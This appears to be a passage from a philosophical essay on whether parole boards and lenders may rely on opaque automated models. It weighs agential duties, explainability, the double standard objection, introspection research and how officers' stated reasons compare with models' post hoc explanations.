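Whoever watches the model also has to decide what counts as a fault. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes a monitor that would help a university official oversee an opaque admissions system by checking the fairness of its outputs. The monitor could make her more than a "mere button-pusher", but it works only if someone first chooses parameters that are morally permissible and suit the context. For example, they might have to decide how similar two candidates must be before a large difference in their scores becomes suspicious. Robbins would recognise the difficulty, since checking a model from the outside also requires moral knowledge.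 But people don't need enough of it to write the whole admissions rule, so his catch doesn't make the monitor redundant.

Even a complete record of decisions can mislead when software restricts the reasons people can give. Tech Policy Press describes eCAT, a program that examiners use to assess American disability claims and that produces the written explanation a court later sees. If examiners cannot enter a line of reasoning in the program, it never appears in the explanation, and the judge has no indication that the software left it out. A judge who read 1,000 of these records might conclude that the examiners had never seen grounds for an exception, when in fact they had no place to record any.

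## Deciding whether the judgment may be left to a machine

Suppose a parole board relies on a model that uses sound evidence and applies exactly the rule the board would have chosen. The board keeps a prisoner in prison for another year, and a fair-minded board would have done the same without the model. The prisoner could still complain that nobody had thought about him. If that complaint is justified, the board has breached an agential duty, a duty to have someone capable of moral judgment do the reasoning.

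### The argument from agential duties

Grant and colleagues discuss these duties under the heading "Beyond decision rules" and then connect them to the explainability thesis, so they evidently think that an acceptable rule is not all that decision-makers owe people. One way to reconstruct an argument from agential duties is:

1. Some decisions about a person call for practical reasoning about that person, which means working out which facts about him matter and what they justify doing.
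2. A decision-maker may delegate this reasoning, but only to someone who is capable of moral judgment and uses it on the case.
3. An automated system is not capable of moral judgment.
4. So a decision-maker that leaves the reasoning to an automated system breaches a duty to the decision-subject, even if the result is right.

Many decisions about people don't call for such reasoning. If a council gives a free bus pass to everyone over 65, a computer can check the dates of birth, and there is no point in a person reflecting on each case. Parole decisions do call for it. If a prisoner's file records a fight and he says he stepped in to protect his cellmate, someone has to decide whether to believe him, and then whether that kind of fight should count against him at all. Loan decisions probably fall somewhere in between.

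Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue more broadly that decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not yet ready to handle and may never be. The bus pass example suggests that this is too strong as a claim about every decision. But they also object that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data, which changes the nature of the decision. This fits the parole case, where the fight is reduced to "one disciplinary offence" and nobody asks about the cellmate.

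The argument allows the use of forecasts. A model that estimates a prisoner's chance of reoffending supplies evidence, and the parole board must still decide what that evidence justifies. The board risks breaching the duty when the model's output is "release" or "refuse", or when a score alone decides the case.

It can matter who makes a judgment even when the result is the same. A friend's apology, for example, is worth much less if his assistant wrote and sent it, however well she did it. People who care only about outcomes will still reject the conclusion, since a prisoner rightly refused parole because of a model's prediction seems to have lost nothing. They could add that loan applicants care about getting the loan, not about who considers their application, and for small loans this is probably right. The duty is more plausible when a decision condemns someone or takes away years of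 his life.

### A caseworker and a model

Suppose the board has 60 cases this month and asks an experienced caseworker to decide them under its guidelines. One guideline says to refuse any prisoner who plans to live with a former accomplice. A prisoner wants to move in with his brother, who once committed a burglary with him, and the caseworker learns that the brother is dying and needs nursing. She sees that the guideline wasn't meant for this, releases the prisoner, and tells the board to amend the guideline. The board never thought about this man, but it has met its duty because the caseworker thought about him.

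Now suppose the board replaces her with an opaque model that gives the same 60 answers. The board has delegated the same task, but this time nobody has considered the prisoners. The board could also breach its duty with a human delegate. If it knew the caseworker signed refusals without opening the files, her capacity for moral judgment would not excuse the board, because she wasn't using it.

A rival account of delegation is more favorable to the board. According to *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021), delegation is ideal when all the delegated tasks contribute to the person's goal as intended. The person then controls the outcome indirectly, by setting the overall goals, and retains full moral and causal responsibility for what the machine does. One of the paper's examples is a human resources employee who uses software to rate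 applicants' CVs.

However, the board can be fully responsible for a decision without anyone having considered the prisoner. A father who leaves his toddler alone for the evening is still responsible for her, which is why he has done wrong. The ideal is also hard to meet with an opaque model, because if the board doesn't know which factors in the model weigh against prisoners, it will struggle to tell whether the model serves the board's goal as intended.

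People may not feel as responsible as this account says they are. A laboratory experiment in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl 2021) suggests that handing a task to a machine relieves decision-makers of more guilt than handing it to another person. The researchers infer that artificial agents could give people a stronger incentive to delegate morally sensitive decisions. The experiment is about how people judge delegation, so it can't show that delegating to a machine is actually worse. But it gives a board some reason to be suspicious of its own comfort in leaving hard cases to its model.

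### Why it helps if people can read the rule

A short list of rules is no more a moral agent than a neural network is. If the objection to an opaque model is that it can't exercise moral judgment, the same objection applies to an interpretable model, so it is unclear why the argument should support the explainability thesis.

The most promising reply is that people can do the reasoning in advance. Suppose the board is considering a list of rules, one of which refuses release to anyone who took part in a fight in the past year. A member objects that this would punish a man for defending his cellmate, so the board adds an exception. The members argue about whether a year is too long and eventually adopt the list. Software that applies the list carries out reasoning that the members have already done, much as a clerk would. The members can't do the reasoning in advance for an opaque model because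 they don't know which facts it uses or how much weight it gives them. The developers haven't done it for them either. Ferreira points out in *Inscrutable processes* that people author the training process but not the resulting algorithm.

When the board relies on an opaque model, nobody reasons about the individual prisoners or the considerations that decide their cases. A defender of the model might say that the board fully understands the rule it has adopted, "do whatever the model recommends", and that it adopted the rule after studying the model's record. But this reasoning is about the model. When the board chose its caseworker, it also reasoned about her and not the prisoners, which was acceptable because she then reasoned about them.

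The reply supports interpretable models only if people read and think about them. A board that buys a list of rules from a vendor and never opens it has not done the reasoning, just as if it had bought a black box. A readable model can also be too long for a board to debate term by term. Caruana and colleagues' model of hospital readmissions had more than 4,000 terms.

A more serious limitation is that the board reasons about kinds of people when it approves a rule. The members who approved the exception for defending a cellmate had never heard of the man who now benefits from it. If the board owes him reasoning about his own case, software that applies the list doesn't provide it either. Tasioulas reaches a similar conclusion about courts in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*. He thinks a system can't answer for a ruling as a judge can, even if its makers can state its rules in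 ordinary language and the legal justification for the ruling really is what produced it.

The table compares five ways in which the board might decide.

| Arrangement | Has a capable person reasoned about the considerations? | Has a capable person reasoned about this prisoner? |
|---|---|---|
| The caseworker hears him and decides | Yes | Yes |
| Software applies a short list that the board debated | Yes | No |
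| Software applies a short list that nobody on the board read | Not on the board's behalf | No |
| Software applies an opaque model's verdict | No | No |
| A board member hears him and decides, with an opaque estimate of risk | Yes, except for those behind the estimate | Yes |

If the board owes prisoners only a rule that capable people have thought through, the duty directly favours readable rules over opaque verdicts. If it owes each prisoner reasoning about his own case, a person has to consider that case, and a readable list mainly helps her do so. She can see, for example, that the list makes no allowance for a dying brother, but she can't tell whether an opaque recommendation already accounts for him.

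For most loans, a rule that people have thought through seems enough. Parole and sentencing are different because the facts that ought to change a decision are hard to list beforehand. In lending, then, agential duties support the explainability thesis, at least where the model makes the decision rather than just estimating risk. In parole, they support the broader view that a person should decide, which also rules out letting a readable model decide alone.

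### What moral judgment requires

The argument also assumes that automated systems can't exercise moral judgment. In a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser gave two related arguments, one of which is that moral judgment isn't codifiable, meaning no list of rules can capture it. In a passage that Susienka quotes, they say that moral judgment requires the ability either to engage in wide reflective equilibrium (adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together), to perceive certain facts as moral considerations, to use moral imagination, or to have moral experiences with a particular felt quality. They hold that robots can't have any of these abilities, even in principle.

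Their other argument is that even if a machine gave the same answers as a good person, it would not be acting for the right reasons. Similarly, a man who visits his aunt in hospital only to secure his inheritance does what a good nephew would do, but she would be hurt to learn why he came.

The argument that moral judgment cannot be codified is weaker against machine learning than it first appears. Nobody can write down a full set of rules for recognising a face, yet computers learn to recognise faces from examples. If moral judgment is similar, the argument counts first against short, readable lists of rules. An opaque model that has learned from thousands of cases might come closer to good judgment than four rules do. A defender of the explainability thesis who relies on this argument may therefore end up supporting the use of opaque models.

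The argument from right reasons doesn't have this drawback, and Tasioulas gives a legal example that supports it. Lex Machina is a system that apparently predicts the results of American patent cases more accurately than patent lawyers do. It uses data about more than 100,000 past cases, such as the names of the judges and law firms. If a court let it decide cases, its rulings might usually agree with the law, but the law wouldn't be the reason for them.

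The legal scholar Eugene Volokh thinks an AI judge is good enough if its opinions persuade a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. On this test, an opinion has to give reasons that support the ruling, but they needn't be the reasons that led to it. Tasioulas replies that a litigant wants assurance that the ruling didn't agree with the law by coincidence, and that a justification can't provide this assurance if it played no part in producing the ruling. A court that applied readable legal rules would do better on this point, since the law would at least explain the result.

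### Answering for the decision

In a wider argument about proposals to replace judges with AI, Tasioulas sets aside mercy and equity, where machines might be expected to do badly, and asks whether they would serve the rule of law, where consistency ought to give them an advantage. For Tasioulas, the rule of law is valuable mainly because it respects people's ability to weigh reasons and act on them. A decision-maker without that ability can't fully show this respect.

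A human judge commits herself to a verdict as the one the law requires, so she can answer for it to the person it affects. A litigant may value this even if he thinks she is badly wrong, which is partly why people want a hearing even when they expect to lose. In Tasioulas's view, an AI system can't make such a commitment. The people who built and deployed it can answer for having done so, but their responsibility is more diffuse, because they owe it to everyone the system affects and did not make the particular decision.

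Tasioulas also thinks a trial involves reciprocity, because the parties and the judge reason about the same law and the judge can show that she has taken their arguments into account. The chapter opens with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. The slave-doctor rushes between patients, prescribing by trial and error and explaining nothing. The free-born doctor questions the patient, learns from him, and prescribes only after persuading him. Tasioulas compares the slave-doctor's training to that of a machine-learning system. The comparison works best for an opaque system with no human doctor in charge, since a good doctor could use such a system and still talk to her patients.

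Susienka's objection rests on recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that everyone deserves simply as a human moral agent. Susienka argues that in high-stakes decisions this respect requires someone to bear the moral weight, which means endorsing the judgment for this particular person while appreciating what it will do to his life. A judge who only reports a system's sentence hasn't done this, even if every expert would agree with the sentence. The duty is especially strong where a relationship already exists, as between doctor and patient. Susienka adds that people who hand over such decisions also harm their own dignity, because their capacity for moral agency declines when they stop using it.

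This account is hard to apply in full to a bank, because its credit department has no relationship with an applicant like a doctor's with a patient. Its emotional requirement may also be too demanding. Susienka thinks that making a life-changing decision about someone should affect us emotionally, but a judge might hear a case with great care and feel untroubled afterwards. A better requirement might be that someone understands what is at stake for the defendant and gives it proper weight, whatever she feels.

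Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and wants public deliberation to determine which. The article cites Tasioulas and the law professor Aziz Huq as advocates of such a right, but Huq is closer to an opponent. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Huq wants "better machines rather than their substitution with humans". He argues that a right to a human decision might prevent useful reforms, and that we have no reason to prefer human errors unless machine errors are harder to remedy. He also finds that people's interests in participating and in hearing reasons don't justify a general right, but allows that algorithms may not perform as well as humans in some decisions.

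A prisoner who complains that nobody considered him could say the same if the machine were right, so the point about errors doesn't answer his complaint. But it does help show how acting on the complaint might harm others. If insisting on a human judge meant more wrongful refusals, many prisoners would presumably prefer the machine. Tasioulas accepts that gains in accuracy and efficiency could outweigh the loss of answerability, and thinks we have to weigh the gains against the loss for each proposal.

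### Using human judgment on the machine

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, by Wood and Rebera, starts from similar premises and reaches a more permissive conclusion. They agree that machines lack moral judgment, and say that a machine can take over the functions of a human role but never its responsibility. But they think people with good practical judgment can use opaque systems responsibly, because such people can apply that judgment to the systems themselves. An operator can get to know an opaque system much as a skilled animal handler learns from subtle cues what her animal is likely to do.

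Wood and Rebera also treat judgment as a limited resource. They imagine a military commander who can handle the current threats but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. If her deterministic systems and her colleagues can't relieve her, she might let an opaque system intercept incoming missiles and save her judgment for other decisions. But she should not deploy a system if she lacks even a minimal understanding of how it works.

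The missile example doesn't show that a board may leave parole to a model, because a missile, unlike a prisoner, is owed no consideration. Wood and Rebera are more cautious when they discuss a decision about a person. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target but miss that he is bathing, which might make a human hesitate. Knowing a system well doesn't solve this problem. A caseworker might learn from experience that her model does badly with older prisoners and still not know whether a particular prisoner's fight in March worsened its assessment of him.

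The idea that judgment is scarce applies to parole boards. A board with 80 cases and 40 hours a month has half an hour for each. If it let a model approve the 50 most straightforward releases, it would have 80 minutes for each of the remaining 30 prisoners, and everyone it refused would have had a hearing. No person would have considered the cases of the 50 prisoners released. Few of those prisoners would complain, but their victims might, so the board would also need to consider what it owes the victims.

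### Ferreira's division of deliberative labour

Ferreira argues that relying on guidance we can't understand is often good. Someone who follows guidance and knows what justifies it shows knowing conformity, while someone who just does what it says shows mere conformity. In Ferreira's example, one child avoids a hot stove because she knows it will burn her, and another avoids it because her parents told her to. Neither gets burnt, although only the first understands the danger.

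Ferreira builds an "alternative method model" on this example. A worthwhile practice, here kitchen safety, sets a goal, such as not getting burnt. The privileged method of reaching that goal reflects the reason for having it, so the child stays away from the heat. An alternative method, such as obeying her parents, leads to the same result without giving her that reason. Ferreira holds that the child may use the alternative method if it reaches the goal systematically and not by luck.

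People often rely on judgments without assessing the reasoning behind them. Patients follow medical advice that they could properly assess only by training as doctors, and courts sometimes accept another court's conclusion without examining its reasoning. Ferreira calls this a division of deliberative labour and argues that it can include algorithms. A bank manager may rely on an algorithm that sorts business loan applications into risk categories, even if no one can explain its classifications. If we refused all such help, we could achieve only what we can work out for ourselves.

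Ferreira admits that mere conformity is second best, because people who don't understand the guidance they follow can't easily extend it to new cases. A child who knows only that she mustn't touch the stove may burn herself on an iron. Similarly, a bank manager who learns that the algorithm considers customer reviews won't know how much weight to give them.

The stove example shows that one person can rely on another's reasoning, but Ferreira needs it to show that the reasoning can be missing altogether. The child doesn't know why she should avoid the stove, but her parents do, and they warned her for her own good. The argument from agential duties already allows this kind of reliance in the case of the caseworker.

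The child's goal is also her own safety. Suppose instead that her parents tell her not to let a boy called Tom into the house, and she turns him away at the door. If her parents know that Tom has measles, somebody has thought about Tom and could give him a reason. But if she is obeying a talking toy that has a good record of choosing playmates, Tom has a complaint, and her being safer doesn't answer it. A business owner whose loan application the bank refuses is in Tom's position. Ferreira asks whether the algorithm sorts applications correctly often enough for the practice of lending to continue, and it could do that while treating the owner badly.

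Even so, Ferreira's defence covers many duties to other people. A nurse owes a sick child a safe dose of medicine, a duty we can state without mentioning anyone's reasoning. She fulfils it by following the dosage chart, even if she couldn't have worked out the chart herself. A well-tested opaque program could do the same job as the chart.

The defence doesn't work if part of what we owe someone is the reasoning. Ferreira comes close to conceding this by allowing that mere conformity isn't enough where understanding is itself the aim, as in education and perhaps in legal judgments. The concession may well extend to parole hearings, which are quite similar to legal judgments, but it is harder to extend to ordinary loans. For loans, the more promising objection is that Ferreira takes for granted that the process has justified ends. A lender that doesn't know what its model counts against people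 can't be sure that the model serves only those ends.

### If a system could exercise moral judgment

Purves and colleagues think machines can never exercise moral judgment, while others claim only that present systems don't. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes contemporary agents as "severely lacking" in the capacity for moral decisions, but the works it cites for this are from 2020 and 2023, and language models have improved a great deal since then. Tasioulas's chapter also began as a 2021 lecture. These sources are poor evidence about what current systems can do, although arguments about commitment or experience don't go out of date in the same way.

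If a system could exercise moral judgment, and did so on each case, the board could delegate to it as it does to the caseworker. The system's opacity would no longer matter for this duty, just as the board doesn't need to inspect the caseworker's brain. Such a system might even meet the duty better than a readable list, since the list can't consider anyone. The board would still have to check the system's evidence and the reasons it acted on. Susienka also asks whether people should hand such decisions to an agent that doesn't share the obligations they have to one another.

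Language models that give reasons in prose seem more like the caseworker than a risk score does. If the board gave a current model the file of the man with the dying brother, the model might well produce the objection that the guideline about accomplices wasn't meant for him. A system that can do this isn't limited to a list of factors that someone wrote in advance. Such an answer is also some evidence of the abilities Purves and colleagues describe, such as testing principles against cases or imagining what a decision will mean for someone. But it isn't good evidence of moral experience, because a system without experience might produce the same words.

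The prose also doesn't show that the stated reasons led to the recommendation. The board could test this by deleting the brother's illness from the file and running the model again. But even if the recommendation consistently changed to "refuse", that wouldn't show that the system was committed to its recommendation or could answer for it, which Tasioulas requires of a judge.

The board may not need to settle whether the model is a moral agent. A judge who is persuaded by a barrister's argument still makes her own judgment, as long as she has examined the argument. Board members could likewise check the model's written case for release against the file, reject the parts they disagree with and adopt the rest. People capable of moral judgment would then have considered the prisoner. They couldn't do this with a bare score of 7 out of 10, which gives them no argument to examine.

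## Comparing the system with human decision-makers

A parole board that refuses to rely on an opaque score will usually rely on people instead, whose reasoning it can't fully see either. A caseworker might turn a prisoner down because he reminds her of someone, write "limited insight into his offending" on the form, and sincerely believe it. If the board accepts her decision but rejects the model's score because it is opaque, it seems to hold the model to a standard that she couldn't meet.

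### The double standard objection

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, develop this objection at length. They support some kind of right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but oppose holding machines to a standard that people can't meet. One of their targets is a House of Lords committee, which in 2018 opposed using any AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could generate a "full and satisfactory explanation for the decisions it will take", a requirement nobody imposes on judges.

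Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can't fully account for what produced their decisions, and they often make up their stated reasons afterwards.
2. We accept their decisions anyway, even in serious matters, as long as they give ordinary reasons.
3. Post hoc methods can supply reasons of the same kind for an opaque model's outputs.
4. The amount of transparency we should demand depends on the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides.
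5. So an opaque model that comes with such reasons is transparent enough for any decision we would let a person make.

A researcher quoted on premise 1 says that a human credit checker is more likely to give a loan to a well-dressed young applicant than to a dishevelled one. Judges are experts and must give reasons, but a judge who has settled on a fair outcome may then search for a precedent to support it. Appeal courts also seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was honest.

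Premise 3 draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between levels of explanation. We explain why Mary stays at home on Saturday night by saying that she is saving for a house. A description of her neurons would be useless to someone who wanted to know why she stayed in. Similarly, someone who applies for car insurance needs to know roughly which factors counted and how much, for example that driving less at night would have got her the cheapest rate.

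Zerilli and colleagues defend premise 4 against several supposed differences between people and machines. A model may affect millions of people, but so may a supreme court, and wider reach only raises the stakes. Nobody can punish a model, but we punish people to correct bad motives, which a model doesn't have. Committee members have to exchange reasons, but people don't always examine the reasons they hear. In a 1978 experiment, for example, people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if she added "because I have to make copies" to her request.

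Premise 3 is the obvious weak point, because a post hoc explanation may misdescribe the model. Zerilli and colleagues can reply that people also misdescribe their own reasoning. The strength of that reply depends on the psychological evidence about how often they do.

### How well people know their own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have "little or no direct introspective access" to their higher mental processes. In one study, researchers pretending to run a consumer survey asked passers-by to judge four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by four to one, according to PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, no one mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked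 about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

These shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair of stockings, so something trivial was bound to determine their choice. The study is therefore weak evidence about decisions in which one option is plainly better. It is more relevant to decisions about borderline loan applicants, who may be almost as alike as the stockings.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that researchers have misinterpreted the study. Introspection is supposed to tell us about the process of deciding, but the sceptics test whether it reveals what caused that process. On this view, a shopper could have known she was comparing how the stockings felt without knowing what influenced the comparison. This may be a good defence of introspection, but it doesn't help a refused loan applicant much. If her accent influenced the loan officer's judgment,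 she needs to know that, and the officer can't tell her.

Experiments on "choice blindness" seem to show that people can give reasons for choices they didn't make. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes the original experiment, which Johansson and colleagues published in 2005. They showed people pairs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, and sometimes asked for an explanation. In some of these trials they secretly swapped the pictures first, so people were asked to explain why they had chosen the face they had rejected. People pointed out only 13% of the swaps.

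Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the swap and keep quiet. They showed 41 people 30 pairs of photographs each on a computer and swapped the chosen picture in eight trials. People reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked which trials it had affected, people identified 84%, with less than one false alarm each on average. Their pupils had also widened at swapped pictures, including ones they said nothing about.

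Detection rates vary a lot between studies. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents reported about 10% of swaps at the time and more than half afterwards, while younger children reported about half straight away. No single figure measures how blind people are to their own choices, because the rate depends so much on the study's design and on who is willing to speak up.

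Grassi and colleagues conclude that people know their own choices better than earlier studies suggested. But their results are less reassuring about people's explanations. Ten of the 41 people reported no swaps during the experiment, yet later identified nearly seven of the eight on average. Eight of these ten said they had given reasons for choosing the wrong picture. If they knew it was wrong, they were explaining a choice they hadn't made because the situation seemed to call for an explanation. A loan officer who has to fill in a box marked "reason for refusal" is under similar pressure to give one.

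So premise 1 seems right if it means that people sometimes give reasons that didn't influence their decisions, and that others can't easily tell when this happens. These experiments don't establish that people are as opaque as a neural network. They also involved choices about stockings and photographs, whereas a parole board has rules to follow and may have to defend its decision later.

### Whether giving a reason commits someone to it

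Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts that people often misreport their motives, but objects to the conclusion that their decisions are never more transparent than a machine's. Someone who gives a reason also commits herself to acting on it in future. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected a candidate for lack of experience. If she then hires someone equally inexperienced, her colleagues will criticise her for inconsistency. She therefore has a motive to make the reason true of her later decisions, even if it wasn't true of the first one. Philosophers call this effect mindshaping.

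Post hoc explanation programs don't change the models they describe. In Peters's example, a program attributes a prediction of reoffending to the prisoner's age, when the model used his ethnicity, which is correlated with age in the records. The explanation will stay wrong in case after case until a programmer notices.

Peters cites some evidence that people do adjust to fit the reasons they give. In follow-ups to the face experiments, when people chose a second time between the same pictures, they tended to pick the one they had originally rejected but then given reasons for. A study of political opinions found a similar change that lasted a week, especially among people who had given reasons.

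These follow-ups show that people stick to a choice they have defended, but not that a stated reason governs their decisions about new cases, which is what a loan applicant would want to know. To support that further claim, Peters relies partly on the observation that people seldom accuse each other of inconsistency, which would be surprising if they often acted against the reasons they gave. In a loan office, though, the lack of accusations might just mean that nobody checks, since each applicant sees only her own refusal. Peters's argument works better in medicine and the courts, where colleagues examine each other's decisions.

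A commitment also does not help the first person refused. If an officer turns a man down because of his accent and writes "short credit history", the man has still lost the loan for a bad reason. Later applicants may also be worse off, because the officer may now refuse people with short credit histories whom she would otherwise have approved, and still hold people's accents against them. Peters acknowledges that a new reason may merge with the old one instead of replacing it.

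The contrast is also less sharp for language models than for the systems Peters discusses. A language model takes its own earlier text as input, so a reason it gives early in an assessment can affect its recommendation. But that reason won't affect the next applicant's case unless the lender carries it over.

People can lose the advantage that Peters describes if they stop writing their own reasons. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) asks whether Nevada referees, who decide administrative cases, may lawfully and morally let generative AI write their reasons. A referee who signs reasons she didn't write may not remember them a week later or feel bound by them.

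Peters's reply is therefore a good objection to opaque models with post hoc explanations, at least where somebody holds people to their reasons. But it isn't a reason to prefer people to interpretable models. If a short list of rules adds 6 points for a missed payment, it will do the same for the next applicant who missed one, without anyone having to feel committed to that reason.

### Applying one standard to both

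Grant and colleagues also discuss the double standard problem, and duties of consideration suggest a simple answer to it. These duties apply to the decision-maker whatever means it uses. A loan officer who doesn't read an applicant's letter has ignored evidence, and one who marks her down for her accent has used a bad reason. If people are opaque, that is another problem for the lender and doesn't excuse using an opaque model. Vaassen, in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, similarly argues that hidden causes threaten people's autonomy whether a human or an AI system carries out the procedure.

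On this reply, premise 4 is true, but we have been too lenient with human decision-makers. A similar proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) would give people a right to reasons when they are refused credit, however the lender made the decision.

If a lender must never act on grounds it can't know, it can't employ loan officers any more than it can use opaque models. A more reasonable duty is to take proper care over one's grounds, and what counts as proper care depends partly on the alternatives. A lender can't hire an officer whose mind it can read, so it gives its officers guidelines and has someone review their decisions. But it can often replace an opaque model with a readable one, so choosing the opaque model when a readable one would do is a failure of care in a way that hiring a loan officer isn't. This leaves open how much accuracy a lender must give up for a readable model.

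In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill also denies that there is a double standard, because people and AI systems are opaque in different ways. The differences that matter to Hill are in how stable, uniform and safe the hidden processes are. Human minds evolved slowly and work in much the same way as one another, so we know roughly how people go wrong. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data, so they may go wrong in ways nobody expects. Hill's most dramatic example is an AI system that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human decision-maker would choose to do. Hill also worries that opaque systems will develop new forms of racism and new ways of hiding them.

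Loan officers are less uniform than this argument requires, since one may favour nurses and another may distrust them. Unless the lender changes it, a model will normally treat identical applications identically, whereas a tired officer may not. Still, Hill seems right that human faults are more familiar. Lenders know about favouritism and laziness and have procedures to catch them. By contrast, one model learned to predict as if asthma protected people from pneumonia, which no doctor would have thought.

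Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2021), arguing that some situations require more transparency from algorithms than from people. Defenders of the explainability thesis don't need this claim if they are willing to criticise human decisions on the same grounds.

### People who cannot say how they decided

A defender of agential duties can answer the objection differently. People can often do something well without being able to explain how. A fluent speaker can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing the rule it breaks. A caseworker may recognise that a prisoner's remorse is genuine, and give it proper weight, without being able to say how she did either. If she really considered him, she has met the duty even if she explains her reasoning poorly afterwards, whereas a model without moral judgment hasn't met it, however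 convincing its explanation is.

Peters gives this reply some support. Skilled judgment often begins as conscious reasoning. A medical student learns why a rule makes sense, applies it deliberately, and after years of practice sees the answer at once. She may even forget the reasons. Her judgment is then opaque to her, but it still rests on reasons that she and her teachers once thought about. Machine learning finds correlations in data without this stage of conscious reasoning.

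Training can also pass on prejudice, as Peters admits. A loan officer whose first manager distrusted bar staff may come to feel that distrust as instinct. Practice doesn't reliably correct such instincts. Doctors often find out whether a diagnosis was right, but a loan officer never learns which of the people she refused would have repaid, so she could grow more confident over twenty years while refusing the wrong people.

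The agential reply shows that people can meet the duty without being able to explain themselves, but it doesn't show that a particular person has met it. A prisoner can't tell whether his caseworker relied on sound instincts or on a dislike of his tattoos, and the caseworker may not be able to tell either. The board therefore needs other evidence that its caseworkers consider people properly.

### The symmetry thesis

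According to the symmetry thesis, nothing is wrong with automated decisions as such. Whether a decision is objectionable depends on its content and justification, not on whether a person or a machine made it. Defenders of the thesis point out that we happily let navigation software choose our route but would be annoyed if a person did so. A doctor who phones a patient to tell him that he needs heart surgery, and gives no explanation, has treated him badly even though no machine was involved.

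They add that no decision is purely automated, since people choose the training data and decide what to use the system for. They still think people have a right to an explanation when a decision seriously affects their ability to act on their own reasons, and when somebody is responsible for giving them the information they need. Automated decisions may call for explanations more often, but only because we tend to understand them less.

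Most of the explainability thesis is compatible with this. The evidential duties and the duty to use an acceptable rule aren't specific to machines. They count against relying on an opaque model because the lender doesn't know the basis for its own decisions. They would count just as much against relying on an anonymous adviser who sent the lender a list of names to refuse.

Agential duties are harder to reconcile with the symmetry thesis. If a prisoner is entitled to have a human being think about his case, the symmetry thesis is false for parole, because it matters who decides. But the duty and the thesis can both hold if he is entitled to have someone capable of moral judgment think about it. The same requirement then applies to people and machines, and a machine fails it only if it lacks that capacity.

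### Questions to ask about officers and models

Suppose the lender has four loan officers who decide 1,000 applications a year, and is thinking of replacing them with the opaque model. An assessor could ask the same questions about the officers and the model.

| Question | Loan officers | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts change the outcome? | Give officers versions of a file that differ in one fact | Run all the versions through the model |
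| Do stated reasons predict later decisions? | Compare an officer's notes with what she does next | Compare post hoc explanations with later outputs |
| Do identical cases get the same result? | Give the same files to every officer | Normally yes, until the lender retrains it |
| Can an unexpected fact count? | Yes, if the officer listens and may act on it | Only if it changes an input |
| Can the lender correct a fault? | Through instructions and training, though habits may persist | Through retraining, though another input may bring the fault back |
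| Has anyone capable of moral judgment considered the applicant? | Yes, if the officer thought about the case | No, if the output settles it |

To test whether postcodes affect officers' decisions, the assessor makes two versions of each of 60 old applications, one with an address in postcode X and one with an address elsewhere. Two officers see one version of each file and two see the other, so there are 120 decisions on each version. The officers refuse the application in 60 of the 120 decisions on addresses in X (50%) and 42 of the 120 on addresses elsewhere (35%). Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 50 tries. None of the officers' notes mention postcodes, but the officers may be sincere about their reasons, like the people who chose the stockings.

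The assessor could run the same test on the model with all 1,000 applications and every postcode in the city, and neither fatigue nor guessing the test's purpose would affect the results. On this question, the opaque model is easier to examine than the officers, which supports the argument of Zerilli and colleagues.

The assessor then checks the officers' reasons. One officer often writes that she refused an applicant because their debts exceeded 40% of their income. Over the next six months she sees 30 applicants with debts above that level, refuses 27, and explains why she made an exception for the other three. A colleague who gives the same reason refuses 16 of his 30, about the same proportion as he refuses among his other applicants. Only the first officer's notes help to predict decisions. The assessor should check the model's post hoc explanations in the same way. At the time of writing,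 Peters knew of no study comparing how well officers' reasons and models' post hoc explanations predict decisions, so the lender would have to find out for itself.

The officers have a clearer advantage when something relevant to an application isn't on the form. The Blog of the APA gives the example of a human adviser who can take into account that an applicant is a student, which an automated system would miss if it didn't collect that information. An officer can do this only if she has enough time and the authority to depart from the usual result. *Crediting Humans* (2025), a study of human involvement in consumer lending, notes that organisations include people in automated processes both to correct recommendations and to assign accountability and liability. An officer who is there mainly to be held accountable may not be able to correct much.

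The postcode test suggests that the lender has been treating some applicants badly for years, and it should correct this whether or not it buys the model. It could start by removing addresses from the files. A model might still work out where an applicant lives from her card payments, but an officer is unlikely to. The lender could also give its officers the short list of rules. It should then compare the opaque model with these improved procedures, because showing that the model is better than four unsupervised officers doesn't show that the lender needs an opaque model.

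## Weighing the duty against accuracy and other benefits

Suppose the lender removes addresses from its files and gives its officers the short list of rules, but the opaque model still makes fewer mistakes than the officers do. Grant and colleagues treat a breach of the duties of consideration as a weighty objection to using the model, but stronger reasons can outweigh a pro tanto duty.

A person may break a promise to meet a friend if she needs to help in a medical emergency, but not if an ambulance was already standing by. Even when she is excused, she owes her friend an apology. Similarly, a lender that wants to rely on an opaque model should show that it can't get the same benefit from a readable one. If it can show this, it still owes its applicants something, such as an easy way to have a person review a refusal.

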